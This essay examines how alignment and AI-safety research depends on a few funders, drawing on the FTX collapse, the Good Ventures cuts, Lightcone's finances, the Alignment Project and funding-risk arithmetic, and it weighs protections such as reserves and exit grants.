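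A review written the month before by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer is more useful. It recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so his recommendation didn't come from an old disagreement. Edinburgh's group had survived the ten years since, but if it needed a significant upgrade, it was probably smaller and poorer than it should have been. Large-scale British funding returned only in 1983, with the government's Alvey programme for advanced computing. By then AI had persisted in Britain for a decade on limited support, while much larger groups at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology continued with American money.

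When the council withdrew, it published a judgement that much of the research was not worth funding, which other British funders could treat as a reason not to fund it either. FTX's failure gave nobody a new reason to doubt the research it had funded, such as the Inverse Scaling Prize or a survey of AI researchers, so alignment projects could approach Open Philanthropy with their scientific reputation intact, even if the association with FTX was embarrassing. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had lost faith in the research or merely wanted the chips for other work.

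### When a field loses its leading scientist

Losing a dominant figure can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, but other researchers published about 8% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

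Azoulay and colleagues favour the explanation that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive. Even after the scientist's death, newcomers were less likely to enter fields where the scientist's former collaborators still had influence over journals and grants.

A funder can also hold back new ideas, because researchers have a reason to choose questions its staff like if it pays for most of their field. Its departure could free them to try others. But newcomers can still apply to the NIH after a scientist dies, while a ​foundation or research council that leaves takes away a source of money for newcomers and researchers already in the field alike. Toma recognised that MacArthur's exit could open nuclear security to new ideas only if new donors paid for them.

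The Superalignment team doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because it lost its leaders and its computing power together, and the leaders stayed in the field. Universities and other companies later worked on weak-to-strong generalization, which looks a little like the arrival of outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study. But OpenAI had invited that work with its paper and grants, so the newcomers hadn't been waiting for the team to disappear.

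### Where industry wants the same skills

The biomedical evidence probably overstates how much pay an alignment researcher would lose. AI companies pay enough that someone who could train and test large models might well have earned more after losing an FTX grant. In biomedicine, by contrast, Tham and colleagues found that staff in interrupted laboratories were slightly more likely to work in industry at first, but slightly less likely after two years.

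Higher pay in industry may make the loss to research worse. A biologist with few good alternatives has a reason to wait three months for a delayed grant, but a machine learning engineer with an offer from a company has much less reason to wait. If she joins the company's alignment team, her research may continue with far more computing power, as it did for some of the people who left OpenAI. But if she builds products instead, there will probably be nobody left to use a replacement grant that arrives months later.

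Many people in AI safety don't have this choice. Philosophers, forecasters, policy researchers and students still in training face a much smaller job market. Their position is closer to that of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in the NIH study, who suffered most. Immigration rules can narrow the options further. Foreign-born staff in the interrupted laboratories were less likely than Americans to end up without a US job, and Tham and colleagues suspect that visas kept some of them at their universities. An independent researcher living abroad on a grant has no such employer and may have to leave the country when the money stops.

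Theoretical alignment research can continue without a funder more easily than laboratory biology can. A laboratory that loses its staff and animals has to stop its experiments, but someone working on a mathematical problem can continue in the evenings while holding another job, though usually more slowly. This is little help to researchers whose experiments need thousands of chips.

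## How exposed are alignment researchers to losing a funder now?

In June 2024, a month after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, AI safety's largest donor also withdrew from part of the field, but it gave notice. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding a handful of areas through Open Philanthropy. It said the cuts were under 5% of its annual grants and under 10% of any one programme, and it told the immediately affected grantees before announcing them publicly. Open Philanthropy directed over $650 million in grants that year, so the cuts were probably worth less than $33 million a year across all causes.

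Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named only research on digital minds, which his staff had wanted to explore. This research asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Commenters on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Good Ventures also stopped supporting most efforts to build the "rationality" community around the website LessWrong, which overlaps heavily with AI safety.

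Moskovitz wrote in the comments that each area used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress. He had dropped the areas where he was least convinced and expected the most trouble. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the work, so better research probably wouldn't have saved anyone's grant.

Several commenters complained that other donors couldn't fill the funding gaps without knowing what they were. Moskovitz replied that he preferred to explain less, because every detail gave critics more to attack. This left grantees who had heard nothing to guess whether their next renewal was in danger.

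### What happened to the groups that lost support

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, lost its Open Philanthropy funding in two stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, mostly for LessWrong. That total includes a $370,000 "exit grant", a final payment towards work Open Philanthropy no longer wanted to support. After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would not accept further recommendations to fund Lightcone.

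In December 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next year, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It had by then settled with FTX's estate, returning around half of what FTX had given it and spending the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. Its annual budget had fallen from $8 million to $3 million, and much of that fall came before Good Ventures announced its decision in 2024. That decision was therefore one of several causes of Lightcone's financial trouble.

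Donations covered Lightcone Infrastructure's net spending of $3.1 million in 2025, including a $1 million interest payment deferred from 2024. That December, Lightcone warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) page showed $1,457,155. Some donors may have given by other routes, but the margin looks thin for an organisation that hosts much of the field's published discussion.

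Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. It thought it had probably also lost significant funding for research on digital minds, and it raised some replacement funds but no long-term commitments. In October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to invite applications. The donor had changed its mind within sixteen months. Researchers who had switched subjects in the meantime had no particular reason to switch back.

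### A fund that lost its manager

The AI Safety Fund's administrator failed while the fund's donors remained solvent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and a non-profit called the Meridian Institute ran it. On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down. It was in a financial crisis, with fewer projects coming in, and said that recent policy changes affecting funding for American non-profits had contributed.

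The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over. The fund's most recent call for proposals had closed in January 2025, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. On 11 December, the Forum named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million between them. Some applicants may have waited most of a year, but the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions no delay, and the recipients may have had their money well before the announcement. The handover can't explain the whole interval, because Meridian announced its closure four months after the deadline.

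The Forum intends to spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects, so researchers with broader ideas can no longer count on the fund. The change also put the Forum, which AI companies founded, in charge of money partly meant to pay for independent tests of those companies' models. There is no sign that the Forum has favoured its members, but previously an outside manager stood between them and the grantees.

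### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still by far the largest source of grants.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $409m | 2025; includes work other than alignment research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29m | The AI share, 86%, of about $34m recommended in 2025 |
| The Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) | Awards from one round that opened in 2025 |
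| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m | The 11 grants announced in December 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3.7m | The balance left when it closed in 2026 |

These sums total about $483 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplies 85%, a rough upper estimate of its share. If only half of its money went to work comparable with the other entries, its share would be 73%. If the table also omits $200 million from other foundations, governments and private donors, it would fall to about 43%. Coefficient Giving probably provides more than half of the funding, as Open Philanthropy did in 2024 with 57%. The apparent rise since then may not be real, because its giving appears to have grown more than sixfold in a year, which suggests that the two figures cover somewhat different things.

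If Coefficient Giving stopped funding the field, other funders couldn't repeat the rescue that followed FTX's collapse. FTX was the smaller of two large funders, and the larger one could take over the grants it liked best. The other sources in the table would have to give more than six times as much to replace Coefficient Giving. Berger called this reliance on one funder a "structural risk" when he announced the 2024 cuts.

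Coefficient Giving has since tried to bring in more donors. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached its founders' target rate of giving. The new name came with a plan for funds that other philanthropists can join. Having more donors would make funding less vulnerable to one of them leaving. But if they all follow the same advisers, a change in the advisers' strategy could still end support for a whole line of research.

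The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, had twelve evaluators in its 2025 round, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists only one funder, Jaan Tallinn. A project that one evaluator dislikes may still win support from another, but if Tallinn stops giving, all 89 organisations recommended that year lose the same source of funding.

Governments are a growing source of funding, as employers and grantmakers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has hired more than 100 technical staff. Besides the Alignment Project, UK AISI runs a Challenge Fund that gives grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security.

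AI companies pay for alignment research mainly through salaries, which the table leaves out. Their outside grants are much smaller. Staff who own shares could become large donors if they can sell them, but there seems to be no public total for what they already give. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon, and it launched its Transformative AI Fund partly to help create organisations that could use it. The expected money won't help researchers who need to replace a funder before it arrives.

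People working alone have fewer places to apply than the totals suggest. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a defence of the Long-Term Future Fund, argued that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fund has since closed, but its successor should help if it makes small grants quickly, as it intends to. The Alignment Project's smallest awards are £50,000, and applicants must name a university, non-profit or company as their host.

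### What would remain of the Alignment Project if a funder left?

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of several funders jointly paying for alignment research. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the new total as £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in subjects ranging from learning theory to economics.

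The average award is £450,000. If OpenAI had withdrawn before the institute chose projects, £21.4 million would have remained, or 79% of the total. The institute could then have funded about 48 projects of average size instead of 60. Or it could have funded all 60 at an average of about £357,000, enough to cover 19 months of a two-year project.

| Who leaves before the awards | Money left | Projects at the average size |
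|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £27m | 60 |
| OpenAI | £21.4m | 48 |
| Everyone who joined in February 2026 | About £15m | 33 |

OpenAI's withdrawal would have been painful, but most of the research could have gone ahead. A Fast Grants recipient in 2024 was more exposed, because OpenAI and Eric Schmidt were that scheme's only funders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its contribution paid for additional projects the institute had already vetted, and did not affect how the institute selected them. Losing the money would therefore have been less disruptive, because the institute would not have had to redesign the programme.

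The calculation is less reassuring for the other contributors, most of whose shares are unpublished. If one of them supplied £10 million, its departure would have removed the funding for about 22 average projects. Some of the support is also hard to replace with cash. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, announced up to $1 million for Canadian researchers. It also listed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, on top of the main fund. A project that relied on the credits might have to be redesigned if they stopped, even if its salaries were still funded.

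If a contributor leaves after the awards, the consequences depend on whether it has already paid and who signed the grant agreement. If UK AISI has promised a university £450,000 in its own name, the institute has to find the missing money. If each contributor is responsible only for its own part, the university bears the loss. The institute's public guidance doesn't settle this, so a careful applicant would ask before hiring anyone.

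Sharing the cost did not guarantee a second round. In February 2026, UK AISI promised to open applications for the next one that summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. No contributor is known to have dropped out, but a researcher who spent the spring preparing an application lost that opportunity much as if one had.

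### Could several funders fail together?

A second funder is much less useful if the same event would make both withdraw. Suppose each of two funders has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. Now suppose a market crash would make both withdraw and has an 8% chance of happening, while each funder has about a 2% chance of withdrawing for other reasons. The chance of losing each funder is still about 10%, but the chance of losing both is about 8%.

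Alignment's private funders have investments in common. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also took part. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Schmidt's foundation, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project, so it has fewer independent sources of support than its long list of contributors suggests.

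How much this matters depends on what each donor has sold and how much it has set aside, which outsiders can't see. Amazon could lose its whole stake in Anthropic and still afford cloud credits. Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, so it doesn't depend on one AI start-up. But the 2022 market fall was one reason Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar, just as FTX's grantees were seeking help.

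One reasonable argument for keeping safety money in AI shares is that if AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when the need is greatest. Investors call this strategy mission hedging. It works less well for grantees, because share prices can also fall without AI progress slowing, for example during a price war between AI companies. Safety research would then lose funding while AI systems kept improving. Donors can reduce this risk by selling enough shares to cover the grants they have already promised.

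Government money depends less on share prices but more on elections and budgets. In 2025 the US government terminated grants for thousands of projects at once, and the Meridian Institute's closure shows that policy changes can also affect a fund financed by companies and private donors.

One funder's scandal can also hurt another funder. Moskovitz wrote that having FTX as another large donor had not protected him from reputational damage, because outsiders treated him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's ideas. The field's evaluators also tend to know one another. Historically, about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators could not recommend money for Lightcone because of conflicts of interest, often friendships. Such rules are sensible, but they may leave a well-connected group with fewer possible backers than its reputation suggests.

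### What protection costs

**Payment in advance** is the simplest protection against a funder breaking its promise, but the Alignment Project normally pays in arrears. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out monthly payments after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, with advance payment only in exceptional cases. For an average award spread over two years, the host organisation has to find about £19,000 each month before AISI reimburses it. A university can easily do that, but a three-person non-profit may not be able to. If the programme ends, neither will have received any money for the following months.

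If the institute paid the team the full £450,000 at the start, its funding would be secure for two years, but the institute would lose most of its power to stop a failing project. Paying six months at a time would limit both risks. If a private donor went bankrupt, the money could also be clawed back, and a recipient who had been paid more in advance would have more to lose. Advance payment is therefore safest from a stable government, though governments often have the strictest rules against it.

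Reserves protect against any kind of withdrawal, but they take a long time to build. A group that spends $50,000 a month needs $300,000 to cover six months. If it raises $660,000 a year and saves the $60,000 it doesn't spend, it will take five years to get there. Many grants don't allow even that much saving. One commenter on the Good Ventures decision said that charities typically get $200,000 for work that costs $200,000, which leaves nothing for reserves or for finding new donors.

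Funders have a reason to limit a group's reserves, since that money could be paying another group's salaries. They can at least ask how long a group's money will last. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very capable AI, told donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* that its basic budget was covered until mid-December 2026.

The best evidence supports having **a second funder**. In the American biomedical study by Tham and colleagues, funding gaps drove people out of laboratories with one major grant but had no clear effect on laboratories with several. Having more funders takes more time, because each has its own forms, deadlines and reports. Replacing one large donor with many small ones takes even longer. Lightcone's appeal for 2026, for example, ran to almost 15,000 words.

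Large funders can unintentionally make it harder for the field to find other donors. Habryka said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged his work on systems for bringing in other donors, and had declined to fund one of them, Lightspeed Grants. A commenter replied that Tallinn was already funding these efforts, so Open Philanthropy's money would not have made the field's funding more diverse. Habryka answered that he had designed Lightspeed to attract donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

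**Exit grants** require a departing funder to pay for work it no longer wants. Lightcone's $370,000 exit grant was an eighth of its last Open Philanthropy award. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it assigned about $2.8 million, three-quarters of its remaining money, to existing applications and projects, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The other $0.9 million went towards a new AI fund. A bankrupt funder can't make exit grants, and they work best when another funder is likely to appear, since otherwise they mostly postpone the recipient's closure.

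A funder could go further and give an independent grantmaker an endowment, a lump sum whose returns would fund it indefinitely. At a 5% return after inflation, $20 million would provide $1 million a year. Moskovitz once suggested something like this for unconventional projects, hoping to distance himself from the choice of what to fund. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever the money paid for, and he came to agree. The endowment might still have been good for researchers.

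**Covering grantees against clawbacks** may cost a funder much less than replacing their grants, but Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer FTX's grantees this guarantee. For example, if a grantee has received $100,000, there is a 20% chance that the donor's estate will demand it back, and a typical settlement is half, the expected cost of covering the grantee is $10,000, a tenth of the cost of replacing the grant.

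The main objection is that a guarantee can make the estate more likely to sue and less willing to settle cheaply, because it knows that a wealthy funder will pay. If the guarantee raised the chance of a demand to 60% and the typical settlement to 80%, the expected cost would rise to $48,000. Keeping the guarantee secret might help, but grantees who didn't know about it would keep hoarding their money.

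One commenter on Open Philanthropy's emergency offer suggested narrower insurance for people who felt morally obliged to return money that no court had ordered them to repay. The insurer would match whatever they returned of their own money, so they couldn't repay grants entirely at its expense. This would limit the insurer's costs, but it would help least the people who had already spent their grants on rent.

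Tallinn and an organisation linked to his fund provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In exchange, Tallinn expected to pay only half of any later grant that the fund's evaluators recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld half reached $1.29 million. The evaluators would have to recommend almost $2.6 million in grants before Lightcone could receive them in full again.
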